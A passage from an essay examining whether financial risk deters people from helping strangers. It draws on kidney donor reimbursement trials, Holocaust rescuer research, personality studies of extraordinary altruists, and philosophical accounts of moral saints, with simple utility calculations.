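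Randomised evidence is scarce and less encouraging. Boulware, Sudan and colleagues (2021), in *Transplant social worker and donor financial assistance*, assigned 300 African American patients awaiting a kidney to ordinary care, help from a social worker, or that help plus financial assistance for their potential donors. After a year, only 39 patients had any new donor activity, such as an inquiry or a medical evaluation, and four had received a kidney from a living donor. The offer of money made no detectable difference, and patients' donors rarely used it. With so few events, though, the trial could not rule out that the offer had halved or doubled the rate. The money was also of no use until a patient had found someone willing to donate a kidney.

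Two trials of repaying kidney donors' lost wages might have given a clearer answer. In *The Living Donor Lost Wages Trial*, Rodrigue, Pavlakis and colleagues (2018) planned to offer donors up to $1,500 or up to $3,000, and to compare both groups with earlier patients whose donors had no such offer. The trial enrolled 453 patients and finished in May 2023, but its registry record, Syfrah's *NCT03268850* (2017), last updated in March 2024, contains no results. The other trial had a randomised group without the offer, but its investigators ended it early, according to Arbor Research Collaborative for Health's *Effect of Lost Wage Reimbursement to Kidney Donors on Living Donation Rates*.

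The National Kidney Registry, which arranges kidney exchanges in the United States, began repaying donors' lost wages and travel costs in 2019, regardless of income. Leonberg-Yoo and colleagues, several of whom work for the registry, report that donations by people earning under $62,000 rose from 20 in 2018 to 137 in 2024, and cite this as a sign that repayment helps poorer donors. But total donations in their data rose from 63 to 434, so the share from people earning under $62,000 was 32 per cent in both years. If money had been the main obstacle, that share should have grown. The registry had also started a mentoring scheme, and nearly five times as many people were registering as potential donors. The article also lists 11 donors earning under $83,000 in 2018, fewer than the 20 it lists under $62,000, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

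### The losses that repayment leaves out

Weak results might also arise because most of these programmes cap what they repay, so they cover routine costs but leave donors to pay the largest ones. *Updates in Kidney Transplantation From the 2022 Banff-Canadian Society of Transplantation* reports that Canadian donors spent a median of C$2,217 of their own money and that at least a quarter spent more than C$5,500, the repayment limit in most Canadian programmes.

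Suppose three-quarters of donors lose $2,000 and the rest lose $8,500. A programme that repays up to $5,500 spends $2,875 per donor on average and leaves a quarter of them $3,000 short. For the same money, it could repay everything above the first $750 of each donor's losses. The cook, with $2,050, could afford to lose $750, but a $3,000 shortfall would put her in debt. If risk is what deters people, the uncapped version should attract more donors even though the average donor is no better off.

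None of the studies above compares two such versions, so any rise in donations could come from the lower cost instead of the lower risk. Donors whose expenses are repaid still face the operation and may have trouble getting life or disability insurance. In *Persistent Financial Burdens and High Donor Satisfaction Among Living Liver Donors*, 34 of 129 donors reported medical complications. The vast majority said they would donate again, but the survey did not include people who never became donors because they decided the risks were too great.

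### Does payment drive out good motives?

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss gave the best-known argument against paying people to help. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), he compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many sold their blood. He argued that a market in blood weakens the wish to give, which economists call crowding out, and attracts people who have a reason to hide their illnesses. In the formula for a helper's choice, a payment reduces the helper's loss but may also lower w, the weight on the other person, or spoil the satisfaction of giving. People help less if this drop in motivation outweighs the payment.

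In 2008, the Swedish economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested whether payment affects people's willingness to give blood by inviting students to have the health examination required of new donors. Among women, 52 per cent agreed to do it unpaid, 30 per cent agreed for about $7, and 53 per cent agreed when they could pass the $7 on to charity. There was no significant effect among men. Schnier and colleagues cite several later field studies that found a strong link between rewards and more blood donation, with no sign that rewards discouraged donors. So a small payment can discourage some people, but it doesn't usually seem to reduce total donations.

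Covering a donor's losses should be less likely to spoil a good motive than paying her a reward, because a donor who only gets back her bus fare and lost wages has gained nothing, and nobody can suspect her of donating for the money. Schnier and colleagues argue this, but they assume it more than they test it. American law similarly forbids "valuable consideration" for an organ but allows repayment of travel, lodging and lost wages.

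Some states go further and give donors tax relief or paid leave. Studies reviewed by Schnier and colleagues found no increase in living organ donation from these laws, but one found an increase in bone marrow donation. Its explanation, which fits both results, was that the benefit was large enough to make up for a minor procedure but not for major surgery. Neither result supports the fear that any financial benefit will put donors off.

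A covered loss can be hard to tell from a reward. *Eliminating financial disincentives to living kidney donation* estimates the total cost to a donor at close to $45,000 and calls for making donation financially neutral. *A fair exchange* proposes paying English donors about £35,000 and openly calls it compensation. The sums are similar, but a flat payment rewards any donor who loses less than the payment, while repaying only documented losses leaves nobody ahead. Iran is the only country where direct payment for organs is legal (Jackson, Haugen and Segev, 2022, *Kidneys for Sale*).

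The distinction also affects what counts as altruism. If a fund repaid the warehouse worker's full $400, paying for the van would no longer be a sacrifice, though a kidney donor who gets every expense back still gives up a kidney. Insurance that covers only the worst outcomes would remove most of the danger but keep the sacrifice, so people who helped under it would still be altruists.

### Protecting rescuers

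Rescuers have no time to arrange insurance, so any protection has to be in place beforehand or come afterwards. Good Samaritan laws are the first kind. California passed the first American one in 1959 to protect doctors who gave emergency care, and every state now has some version. These laws generally protect people who help in good faith from lawsuits over ordinary mistakes, but not over gross negligence. They don't remove the physical risk, so a man who injures his back pulling a driver from a burning car may still lose months of wages.

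Some states also protect people from drug possession charges if they call for help during an overdose. Such charges are a serious risk for a caller who has drugs in the room. Daniel Rees, Joseph Sabia and colleagues (2017) estimated in *With a Little Help from My Friends* that opioid deaths fell by roughly a tenth after states adopted these laws, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Deaths are also an indirect measure of helping, since a patient may die even when a friend calls for help.

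The Carnegie Hero Fund pays for some of what the law doesn't cover. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie set it up with $5 million in 1904, after an explosion at a coal mine near Pittsburgh killed 179 people and two more died trying to rescue them. The fund gives medals and money to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives for others, and it supports disabled rescuers and the families of those who die.

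Carnegie thought heroic action was impulsive, so he did not expect the fund to create heroes. He wanted only to keep injured rescuers and their dependants from suffering financially. If he was right, even generous compensation will have little effect on whether someone jumps into a river, because the rescuer isn't thinking about money at that moment. But it could affect what the rescuer can do for others later, when there are hospital bills to pay.

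## How many people take grave risks for strangers, and who are they?

The Carnegie Hero Fund supports few rescuers. About one American in five million earns recognition for a heroic rescue each year, according to Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*. The rate may be this low because few people care about strangers, or because many do but hardly any will risk their lives for one. Less demanding kinds of help give some idea of which is true.

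### Help that costs little

The polling company Gallup regularly asks people around the world whether they helped a stranger in the past month, and about six in ten adults said yes in 2021. The World Happiness Report's *Doing Good and Feeling Good* says that more people reported helping strangers, volunteering or donating in 2020 and 2021 than in the years before the pandemic. Some respondents may exaggerate, and the question doesn't distinguish small favors, such as giving directions, from larger ones, such as lending a car.

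Experiments don't depend on people's own reports. In a study published in 2019, the economist Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets with no money in them and 51 per cent of those with about $13. People return lost wallets about twice as often as others expect, according to *World Happiness Report 2025*, a release from the UN-backed research network SDSN. In the safe version of Freundt and Lange's dictator game, most students gave something, and the average gift was more than a fifth of their tokens.

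So mild benevolence is common, though it may be very mild. When helping takes thirty seconds, almost any weight w on the recipient's welfare is enough to motivate it.

### Help that could cost an organ or a life

Rhoads and colleagues counted 258 Americans who gave a kidney to a stranger in 2017, or about one adult in a million. Another 5,554 living donors gave one to a person they had chosen. Between 2001 and 2022, about 4,000 Americans and more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom donated to strangers, according to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper that compares such donors with children who become vegetarian on their own.

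Rescuing Jews from the Nazis was far more dangerous. According to the *Fact Sheet on Holocaust Rescue*, one Polish commission has listed 872 Poles whom the Germans executed for it, and several hundred more died in mass executions. Yet *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (Midlarsky, 2005) cites an estimate by the sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner that about 0.5% of people in the occupied countries took part in rescues.

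| Kind of help | How many people gave it |
| --- | --- |
| Any help to a stranger, worldwide, 2021 | About 6 in 10 adults in a month |
| Rescue of Jews under Nazi occupation | About 1 in 200 people during the war |
| A kidney for a stranger, United States, 2017 | About 1 in 1,000,000 adults in a year |
| A heroic rescue that earned recognition, United States | About 1 in 5,000,000 people in a year |

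People are more willing to give when they have less to lose. In *The general public's attitude towards accepting payment for kidney donation*, a survey of 985 people, 91 per cent said they would not give up a kidney while alive, whatever the payment, but 59 per cent said they would give one after their death without payment. The recipient gets a kidney either way, and the main difference is that a dead donor no longer needs it.

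But danger alone can't explain the differences in the table. At the 2017 rate, about one American adult in 200,000 would give a kidney to a stranger over five years, so rescuing Jews was about a thousand times as common, even though donating a kidney is much safer. Allan Massie and colleagues reported in 2024 that the operation had killed fewer than one donor in 10,000 over the previous decade. Opportunity must account for much of the difference. During the war a fugitive might knock on anyone's door, but most people never meet a stranger who needs their kidney or stand beside a river while someone drowns.

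The comparison is rough, because the rescue estimate includes people who helped friends, and medical screening rules out many would-be kidney donors. Official records of rescue are also much narrower than the estimate. By July 2016, Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance authority, had recognised 26,120 non-Jewish rescuers as "Righteous Among the Nations", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Righteous Among the Nations*. To qualify, a person must have risked their life. Yad Vashem's *The German Righteous Among the Nations* acknowledges that this requirement leaves out many people who helped in smaller ways, and the fact sheet notes that as many as 25 people might help a single fugitive.

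### Were the rescuers rich?

Hiding someone for years fits the risk argument better than giving a kidney, which a donor can do only once. It was dangerous, and few rescuers could expect anything in return. Hoffman (2011), in *Does Higher Income Make You More Altruistic?*, asked whether money influenced who became a rescuer. Richer countries had many more rescuers than poorer ones. When he compared rescuers with non-rescuers in the same country, richer people were also more likely to have rescued someone, even after he accounted for things that made rescue easier, such as the number of rooms in a person's home. Hoffman reasons that because the rich had more to lose, the evidence fits the view that altruism rises with income.

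At first this looks like support for the risk argument. But wealth protects people from losing money, not from execution, and in the standard theory a given risk of death should deter rich people more. The cook with $2,050 and the rich helper with $205,000 can illustrate this. Guaranteeing a tenant's rent costs the cook 0.451 units of utility and the rich helper 0.003. Now suppose helping also carries a chance p of being killed. Dying costs the cook some large amount L. With logarithmic utility, it costs the rich helper about 4.6 units more, because she has 100 times as much to enjoy and ln 100 is 4.6. The two find helping equally costly when

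(1 − p) × 0.451 + p × L = (1 − p) × 0.003 + p × (L + 4.6)

L cancels out, and p comes to about 9 per cent. If the danger is lower than that, money worries make helping harder for the cook. If it is higher, the rich helper gives up more.

Nobody knows how high the risk was in occupied Europe. *Research: Rescuers during the Holocaust*, an essay on an online forum, explains that in the east the Germans would probably shoot a rescuer and their family, while in the west prison or a concentration camp was more likely. If the risk was often above 9 per cent and richer people still rescued more, ordinary risk aversion can't explain the difference. Richer people may have cared more, as Hoffman suggests, or been better at avoiding capture, or fugitives may have turned to them more often.

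Money could help in ways that the number of rooms doesn't measure. Hidden people had no legal ration cards, so somebody had to buy their food on the black market, perhaps for years. A rich household could afford this, and could perhaps bribe a neighbour who had noticed the extra food. This would fit the risk argument well, because wealth would make the costs of helping easier to bear.

The way rescuers are recorded could also exaggerate the role of wealth. As the forum essay points out, only Jews can nominate someone for Yad Vashem's award, so if everyone in a hiding place died, there was usually nobody to testify. Suppose 100 rich and 100 poor families each hid someone, and the person survived in 60 of the rich homes but only 40 of the poor ones. The records would then contain 50 per cent more rich rescuers than poor ones, although both groups had been equally willing to help.

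The comparison between countries is even weaker. By 2016, Yad Vashem had recognised 5,516 Dutch rescuers, 1,707 Belgians and 889 Lithuanians, but these countries also differed in how many Jews lived there, how the Germans ruled and how they punished helpers. *Persecution, Pogroms and Genocide* (Becker, Mukand and Yotzov, 2022) cites evidence that even within the Netherlands, Jews faced a higher risk of deportation in municipalities with more collaborating policemen.

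Even if Hoffman is right, most rescuers may not have been rich. Suppose the richest fifth of the population were twice as likely to rescue as everyone else. With an overall rate of one in 200, about one rich person in 120 would have been a rescuer, but two-thirds of all rescuers would still have come from the other four-fifths.

### Upbringing, and a direct request

Samuel Oliner was ten when the Nazis murdered his family in Poland, and a Polish Christian woman helped him find a place to hide. For *The Altruistic Personality*, Oliner and Oliner drew on interviews with more than 700 rescuers and non-rescuers who had lived under the Nazis in Poland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy. They concluded that rescuers tended to form close attachments and feel responsible for people outside their own group. They traced this to childhood, particularly parents who cared about people of other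 backgrounds and disciplined their children by reasoning with them.

The psychologist Eva Fogelman, who also studied rescuers, gave a similar account of their upbringing. The forum essay objects that these accounts rely on memory, and that someone who hid a family may recall a parent's tolerance, while someone who did nothing may recall being told to stay out of trouble. The objection is fair, since interviews held decades later can't rule out that possibility.

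The sociologists Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in *The importance of being asked* (2000). They found that a direct request for help made people much more likely to become rescuers, and that few people who were asked refused. One could conclude that almost anyone would have helped if a fugitive had come to the door. The forum essay comes close to this conclusion, describing rescuers as ordinary people who happened to be personally asked for help.

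Varese and Yaish more cautiously suggest that potential rescuers somehow showed they were willing, and that fugitives then approached them. If only ten people in a village of 1,000 would agree to hide a family, a family that judged its neighbours well might ask eleven and be refused only once. That 91 per cent acceptance rate would not measure the willingness of the 989 people the family never asked. The same selection affects the Oliners' comparison, because if few people refused, most of their non-rescuers had probably never been asked, and some might have agreed.

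*Altruism*, an earlier working paper by Varese and Yaish, describes rescue as a peculiar market in which both sides had to be careful. A willing person might not know how to find anyone to help, and helping the wrong person, such as an informer posing as a fugitive, could be very dangerous. Rescuers dealt with this by helping people they knew or people sent by a trusted go-between, so many were not helping complete strangers. Danger may therefore have reduced rescue partly by keeping willing helpers and fugitives from finding each other, rather than by making people unwilling to help.

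Rescuers often took on more risk once they had started. Fogelman calls this an "upward curve of risk" in Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self*. Someone might begin by smuggling food into a ghetto, then bring a person out, and end up sheltering that person for years. The forum essay tells of a carpenter named Jonas who at first meant to save one Jewish child. He eventually dug several underground hiding places by a river and waited at crossroads to find more people to hide in them, and twelve survived.

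The filter reading of the risk argument predicts the reverse, that people drop out as their exposure grows. However, these stories come from people who carried on. Rescuers also often couldn't stop safely, whereas a donor running out of money can just stop giving. If a rescuer sent a hidden family away and the police caught them, the family might reveal who had sheltered them.

Evidence from Rwanda also suggests that neither character nor circumstances alone are enough. Becker and colleagues describe research on Hutus who tried to rescue Tutsis during the 1994 genocide. The research attributes their actions to personal circumstances (such as having a job or children), values they had learned, and whether they were somewhere they had a chance to act.

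### Six groups of extraordinary altruists

Rhoads and colleagues could measure personality more directly because the people they studied had acted recently. They gave questionnaires to 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others: 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 68 who had given one to a particular person, 55 bone marrow donors, 53 humanitarian aid workers, 27 winners of the Carnegie medal and 12 liver donors. For comparison, they recruited 207 people who had done none of these things.

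Five of the six groups scored higher than the comparison group on honesty-humility, a trait that reflects unwillingness to gain at others' expense. The liver donors scored about as high as the other altruists, but there were too few of them to be sure that they differed from the comparison group. Four groups scored lower on personal distress, the tendency to become upset and preoccupied with oneself in an emergency. No other trait, including empathy, agreeableness and willingness to take risks, distinguished more than three of the groups.

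In two further samples, members of the public expected altruists to be less selfish than average and more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open-minded, but they were mostly wrong.

A smaller group of 217 altruists and 58 others also completed a task that measures social discounting, or how quickly a person's generosity falls as the recipient becomes more distant. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, on which number 1 was their closest friend or relative and number 100 was someone they might recognise without knowing the person's name. For seven places on the list, they made a series of choices between keeping money and giving it up for that person. Rhoads and colleagues fitted the answers to a curve:

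v = V₀ / (1 + k × (N − 1))

Here N is the person's place on the list, V₀ is the amount that the participant would give up for number 1, and k measures how quickly the amount falls. Their estimates imply the following amounts for a man of average age:

| Recipient's place on the list | Comparison group | Donors of a kidney to a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $86 | $86 |
| 10 | $55 | $75 |
| 50 | $21 | $48 |
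| 100 | $12 | $33 |

The typical man and the kidney donor would give up the same amount for the person closest to them, but for a near-stranger the typical man would give up 14 per cent of that amount and the kidney donor 39 per cent. This measures w almost directly. Aid workers, liver donors and people who had given a kidney to someone they chose also discounted strangers less than the comparison group. For marrow donors and Carnegie medallists, the difference was not statistically significant.

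These traits don't reliably identify altruists. When Rhoads and colleagues combined the best predictors in a model, it scored the altruist higher in 76 per cent of pairs of one altruist and one other person. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent. They also tested people after they had acted, so giving a kidney might have made someone care more about strangers. Rhoads and colleagues doubt this, partly because altruists didn't rate themselves as especially compassionate and tend to say in interviews that anyone would have done the same. To settle this, researchers would have to test hundreds of thousands of people and wait a decade or more for a few to become donors or rescuers.

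The results are weak evidence about wealth. People with household incomes above $90,000 were no more likely to be altruists, but Rhoads and colleagues had recruited a comparison group with similar incomes, which would hide most of any real difference. The altruists also took different levels of risk. Giving bone marrow is much safer than pulling someone from a fire, and aid workers are usually paid.

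*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that people who gave a kidney to a stranger were more concerned than others about harm and suffering. They valued loyalty to their own group as much as other people did, so caring about strangers didn't seem to make them care less about those close to them.

### Places where life goes well

In *Geographical Differences in Subjective Well-Being Predict Extraordinary Altruism*, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and Abigail Marsh compared American states to test the idea that good circumstances, such as a decent income and good health, make people happier and give them a greater sense of purpose, which in turn makes them kinder. States whose residents reported higher well-being had more people who gave a kidney to a stranger. Differences in income, age, education and health didn't explain the link, and neither did religion, according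 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Altruistic Acts More Common in States With High Well-Being*. States with higher incomes had more donors mainly because their residents also had higher well-being.

The study included only 955 donors in about a decade, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Extraordinary Altruism*, and none were from Delaware or Mississippi. Delaware has about 0.3 per cent of the American population, so at the national rate it would have had about three donors, and a state that size would have none by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Mississippi would have had about nine, so chance is a poor explanation there. Utah had by far the highest rate. If the whole country matched it, there would be more than 900 additional donations a year, but that would still be fewer than one donor a year for every 200,000 adults.

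A pattern among states may not hold among individuals. Donors in a prosperous state could be its poorer residents, or the state could simply have better transplant hospitals. Surveys of individuals find a similar pattern, but they measure only willingness to donate. *Factors Associated with the Willingness to Become a Living Kidney Donor* found that in Poland, each extra point on a life-satisfaction scale was associated with about 3 per cent higher odds of being willing to donate a kidney. The figures in *Factors Associated With Willingness to Become a Living Organ Donor*, an American study, imply that among people who gave a clear answer, 80 per cent of those with incomes below $20,000 said they were likely to donate, compared with 88 per cent of those with higher incomes.

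An eight-point gap is modest, given how much money could matter to a donor. The answers also predict little about actual donation, since seven times as many participants called themselves likely to donate as unlikely. In surveys Marsh cites, 11 to 54 per cent of adults say they would consider giving a kidney to a stranger, but hardly any of them do.

The pattern is similar across countries. *Global Variation in Subjective Well-Being Predicts Seven Forms of Altruism* combined national figures on giving money, volunteering, helping strangers, donating blood, marrow and kidneys, and treating animals humanely. All seven were more common in countries with higher well-being, and well-being again accounted for part of their link with wealth and health. But helping others also makes people happier, according to the World Happiness Report chapter, so causation may run in both directions.

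Someone with savings, good health and supportive relatives can absorb large losses and is also likely to be satisfied with life. Well-being could therefore predict donation because satisfied people care more about others or because they are more secure, so its bearing on the risk argument is unclear. Separating the two explanations would require data on people who are secure but unhappy, or happy but insecure, which state averages don't provide.

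### Do they bear risk more easily, notice it less or care more?

If people who take grave risks for strangers can bear the losses more easily, the risk argument is largely right, and protecting other people from those losses should lead many more to take such risks. The best evidence for this is Hoffman's rescuers and the happier states. But programmes that repay kidney donors' costs have had mostly weak or uncertain effects, and money can't replace a kidney or make a bullet less deadly.

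They might instead persist because they underestimate the danger, in which case telling them the odds would make many of them stop. This is a poor explanation for kidney donors, whose doctors explain the risks during months of tests. Rhoads and colleagues also did not find that altruists consistently perceived less risk than other people. Maria N., who sheltered 30 Jews in her home in Poland, told Midlarsky that she was "always afraid". Fogelman, however, reports that rescuers thought about the person in trouble, not the danger to themselves and their families. This may describe the first few minutes, when someone was standing at the door, better than the years that followed.

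The evidence best fits the view that people who take grave risks for strangers see the same risk as others do but care more about the person they help. Suppose a transplant gives the recipient ten more years of life, and the donor considers the operation, the recovery and the later risks as bad as losing three months of her own. She will donate if w, the weight she gives the recipient's welfare relative to her own, is above 3/120, or one-fortieth. A person who gives a stranger's welfare 39 per cent of the weight she gives her own is well above that threshold.

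Even a person who counts a stranger at 14 per cent, like the typical man in the comparison group, would refuse to donate only if donating felt as bad to him as losing about 17 months of life. Some people probably do dread surgery that much, and choices about small sums of money may be a poor guide to choices about an organ. But many others have never seriously considered donating, because no one has asked them. A higher w helps explain who donates, but it can't explain why donors are as rare as one in a million.

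In the risk argument, saints are people who give their own losses little weight, so they should also be unusually relaxed about dangers that help nobody. Rhoads and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in the altruists' answers about risk. They also gave the personality questionnaire to a small group of BASE jumpers, who parachute from cliffs and buildings. About one in 60 BASE jumpers dies doing it each year. The jumpers scored lower than similar Americans on emotionality, which includes fearfulness, but unlike the altruists, they didn't stand out for honesty-humility.

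A kidney donor or a rescuer therefore seems to value her own safety about as much as other people do. If she loses her job during recovery, or the police search her house, it will hurt her as much as it would hurt anyone else with the same savings and family.

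## What lets a saint keep giving?

Caring about strangers, as the kidney donors and rescuers did, makes people willing to help but doesn't replace what they lose by helping. If the only evidence that they are saints is that they keep helping, calling them saints doesn't explain how they do it. An explanation would have to identify something in a helper's life or character that other people lack, and show how it lets her keep helping through bad months.

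### Acts beyond duty

The word "supererogation" comes from a Latin verb for paying out more than one owes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), it first appears in the Latin New Testament's parable of the Good Samaritan. The Samaritan gives an innkeeper two coins to look after a wounded stranger and promises to repay anything more the innkeeper spends. He makes a fixed payment and an open-ended guarantee, much as the cook does for her tenant.

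Catholic theologians used the idea of going beyond duty for centuries, but it played little part in modern moral philosophy until J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes" in 1958. Philosophers usually sorted actions into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. Urmson objected that this leaves no place for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The soldier had no duty to sacrifice himself, since nobody could have blamed him for holding back. But calling his act "permitted" puts it in the same class as ordering tea instead of coffee. Urmson therefore argued for another class of actions, which are good to do but not bad to leave undone.

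A later paper, also called *Saints and Heroes*, sets out his definitions. A saint goes far beyond duty, either effortlessly or by controlling contrary inclinations and interests. A hero also goes beyond duty, either effortlessly or by controlling fear. The soldier is a hero, and a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague is a saint. The risk argument is about people like the doctor, who has to accept the danger every day, whereas the soldier can make his sacrifice only once.

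Urmson was classifying acts, so he didn't need to explain how the doctor keeps going. In 1988 he said he regretted bringing the theological term into moral philosophy, because people had come to use it for everything from dying for others to being considerate.

### Loving saints and rational saints

Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, set a higher standard, defining a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She described two kinds. The Loving Saint finds happiness in other people's happiness and will gladly give up a fishing trip or a stereo for their sake. The Rational Saint would enjoy the fishing trip as much as anyone but puts morality first, and "feels the sacrifice as such".

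Only the Loving Saint resembles the saints of the risk argument, who give their own losses little weight. The Rational Saint feels each loss in full but gives anyway, so he has the same reasons to stop as an ordinary person each time he is asked to give. The kidney donors in the previous section don't quite fit either description, since they seemed to value their own safety about as much as other people do but cared more about strangers.

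Wolf was glad not to be a moral saint. Someone who spends every free hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand, and she thought such a life might be "strangely barren". She suspected the Loving Saint of being blind to some of what the world has to offer, and the Rational Saint of self-hatred or a pathological fear of damnation. She still thought it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn or Jane Austen. She concluded that people can have good and not particularly selfish reasons for being less moral than they could be.

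If Wolf is right, sustained altruism would be rare even in a world without risk. A dentist with a secure income might stop giving her weekends to others because she wants to play the oboe. Insurance would not change her mind, because she is certain to lose that time if she keeps giving. Wolf's explanation therefore competes with the risk argument.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints are eccentric, often uncomfortably truthful, and unusually capable of joy. He thought they have time for things that don't have to be done because they trust in a divine goodness that is adequate to every need. People with that outlook may keep giving longer than people who feel they must meet every need themselves. *Hip to Be Square*, a more recent defence of saints, also argues that Wolf's definition misses how complex they are. Edward Lawry went further and counted anyone of real integrity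 as a saint, in which case the risk argument's exception for saints might cover a good part of the population.

### Paul Farmer

The most detailed reply, *What Moral Saints Look Like* (Carbonell 2009), takes its example from Tracy Kidder's biography of Paul Farmer, an American doctor who co-founded the charity Partners In Health and treated thousands of the world's poorest patients. According to Carbonell, Farmer took no salary, slept no more than four hours a night, lived alternately in a hut and in the basement of his office, and walked for hours to reach patients in rural Haiti. He was also funny and sarcastic, liked action films, and once wrapped a six-pack of beer as a Christmas present for a homeless alcoholic patient.

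Carbonell argues that Wolf's endlessly patient and charitable saint would defeat himself, because he would trust people who don't deserve it. A saint who treats every request as legitimate will soon have nothing left to give. Farmer tried to interpret people generously but had no patience with bureaucrats who delayed his patients' drugs. Carbonell adds that Farmer was preoccupied with the poor and the sick rather than with whether he was being good.

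Farmer's case is mixed evidence about risk. He didn't grow up rich. For much of his childhood his family of eight lived in an old bus in a trailer park, and later on a fishing boat. But he earned a medical degree and a doctorate at Harvard. When he died in 2022, he was a professor and head of department there, according to an editor's note in the Harvard Gazette's *To be horrified by inequality and early death* (2018). Carbonell also reports that he signed an entire paycheck over to a patient facing eviction. A Harvard-trained doctor who gives away a paycheck can earn another, which the patient probably couldn't do.

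Farmer had few wants, other people funded his work, and he had a profession to fall back on. A poor person might keep giving for similar reasons. Her own losses may matter little to her, she may need little, others may support her, or she may expect a reward after death. Some of these reasons come close to repayment.

### Caring little about one's own losses

A person who gives her own losses little weight in effect has a high w, so her helping alone doesn't show whether she cares little about herself or a great deal about others. Either way, she easily meets the condition of no return because she isn't asking for anything.

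But indifference to loss also makes ruin more likely. If the cook gave her own losses no weight, she could spend her $2,050 on deposits for four tenants and then be unable to cover even one default.

The best-known evidence that such people exist is *Some Do Care* (Colby and Damon, 1994), a study of 23 Americans with long records of moral commitment. According to Spirituality & Practice's review of the book, they included Suzie Valadez, who fed and clothed thousands of poor Mexicans and arranged medical care for them, and Charleszetta Waddles, who founded a mission in Detroit. The publisher describes lives of "grave risk and sacrifice", but many of the people studied denied making sacrifices. *What Moral Heroes Are Made Of*, an Observer-Reporter column about the research, explains that their moral goals had become part of who they were. Helping the poor felt as ordinary to them as doing the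 dishes, and they felt out of sorts when they weren't doing it.

This sounds like the Loving Saint, and it could explain why they didn't lose interest. But a woman who spends her wages on other people's dinners has less for her own emergencies, even if she gives gladly and feels no sacrifice. Some of the 23 may also have been modest, or may have stopped noticing what they had given up decades earlier. Colby and Damon chose people who had kept going, so we can't tell from the interviews how many others felt the same and went broke. At least one of the 23, Jack Coleman, had other resources to draw on, having been president of a college and of a foundation.

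If these people enjoyed the work, one could object that they did it for the enjoyment, even though nobody gave it to them as repayment. One way to check is to ask whether a helper would still act if she would never learn the outcome. She would still pay the tenant's deposit if she wanted him to be housed, but she might not if she wanted the pleasure of seeing him housed.

### Needing little

Cutting one's needs is a more practical protection. Suppose the cook takes home $2,000 a month and keeps helping tenants at an average cost of $575 each. The table shows how many tenants she could help in an average year without drawing down her savings, and how long those savings of $2,050 would support her if she lost her job.

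| Monthly living costs | Monthly surplus | Commitments per year | Months her savings would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,900 | $100 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| $1,700 | $300 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| $1,500 | $500 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| $1,300 | $700 | 14.6 | 1.6 |

She could help five times as often by cutting her spending by about a fifth, from $1,900 to $1,500. The effect is this large because she gives from what is left over, which at first is very little. Many people on ordinary wages could do this without being saints in any stronger sense, if they have no children to feed and rent doesn't already take most of their budget.

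Frugality does much less to reduce her risk. The same cut adds only about nine days to the time she could live without wages, and it does not lower a hospital bill. To become safer, she would have to save some of her new surplus before giving the rest. If she saved all of it for a year, she would have $8,050, enough for more than five months at her reduced spending.

Of the protections discussed here, needing little best meets the condition that the helper gets nothing back from anyone. But altruism also requires the helper to give something up. Wolf wondered whether a saint who gives up pleasures so easily ever really loved them, and a man who has no use for a second coat loses little by giving it away. Farmer does seem to have cared about such pleasures. He enjoyed a good restaurant when Kidder took him to one, so he was presumably giving something up when he lived on airline peanuts.

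### Living on other people's support

Catholic teaching distinguishes precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which are for the few who seek perfection. One counsel, to sell one's possessions and give to the poor, comes from Jesus's advice to a rich man who wanted to be perfect. Anyone who did this without a community's support would soon need charity too. Religious orders solved this problem by having their members give up personal property and supporting them communally. Under the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict, a monk may not own even a pen, but the monastery has to provide whatever he needs.

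This is risk pooling in an extreme form. Suppose that each of fifty monks has a one-in-twenty chance every year of an illness that costs $20,000 to treat. A monk on his own would need $20,000 in reserve to be safe. Together they need an average of $1,000 each a year, with a standard deviation of about $616 if the illnesses are independent. In the farmers' pool described earlier, a member could keep his grain after a good year and leave. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty can't do this because he has no private share to keep.

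The order still needs income, and much of it has come from the rich. Medieval monasteries often lived on rents from land that wealthy patrons had given them. Francis of Assisi tried to avoid this in his Rule of 1223 by forbidding his friars to accept money and having them rely on work and alms. But they still needed houses and churches, so for decades the popes formally owned these for them. Farmer depended on donors too. When Kidder asked who was paying for a trip to Cuba, the answer was the Soros Foundation, the Cuban government and a church group.

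Some people who seem to be saints without money rely on someone else's. This partly supports the risk argument, because wealth still absorbs their losses. But it also shows that the helper needn't be wealthy or indifferent to loss. A rather cautious woman could nurse strangers for forty years if her convent fed her and would look after her in old age.

A nurse's board and lodging are a wage if she would stop nursing once she could get them elsewhere. If a benefactor offered to keep her for life whether or not she nursed, and she carried on, then she isn't nursing in exchange for her keep. By this test, a monk who joined his order mainly to be fed is not an altruist. A paid aid worker can be one if she would continue the work without needing the salary.

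### Expecting a reward after death

Jesus also told the rich man that he would have "treasure in Heaven", which sounds like a return. Let B be what the recipient gains, L what the helper loses, R the value of the reward and q the chance, in the helper's own opinion, that helping will earn it. She then helps if

w × B + q × R > L

The cook loses 0.451 units of utility by guaranteeing the rent. If she thinks she has one chance in a hundred of earning a reward worth 100 units, the expected reward is 1 unit, and she should help even if she doesn't care about the tenant. Such a belief could motivate enormous sacrifices without any benevolence.

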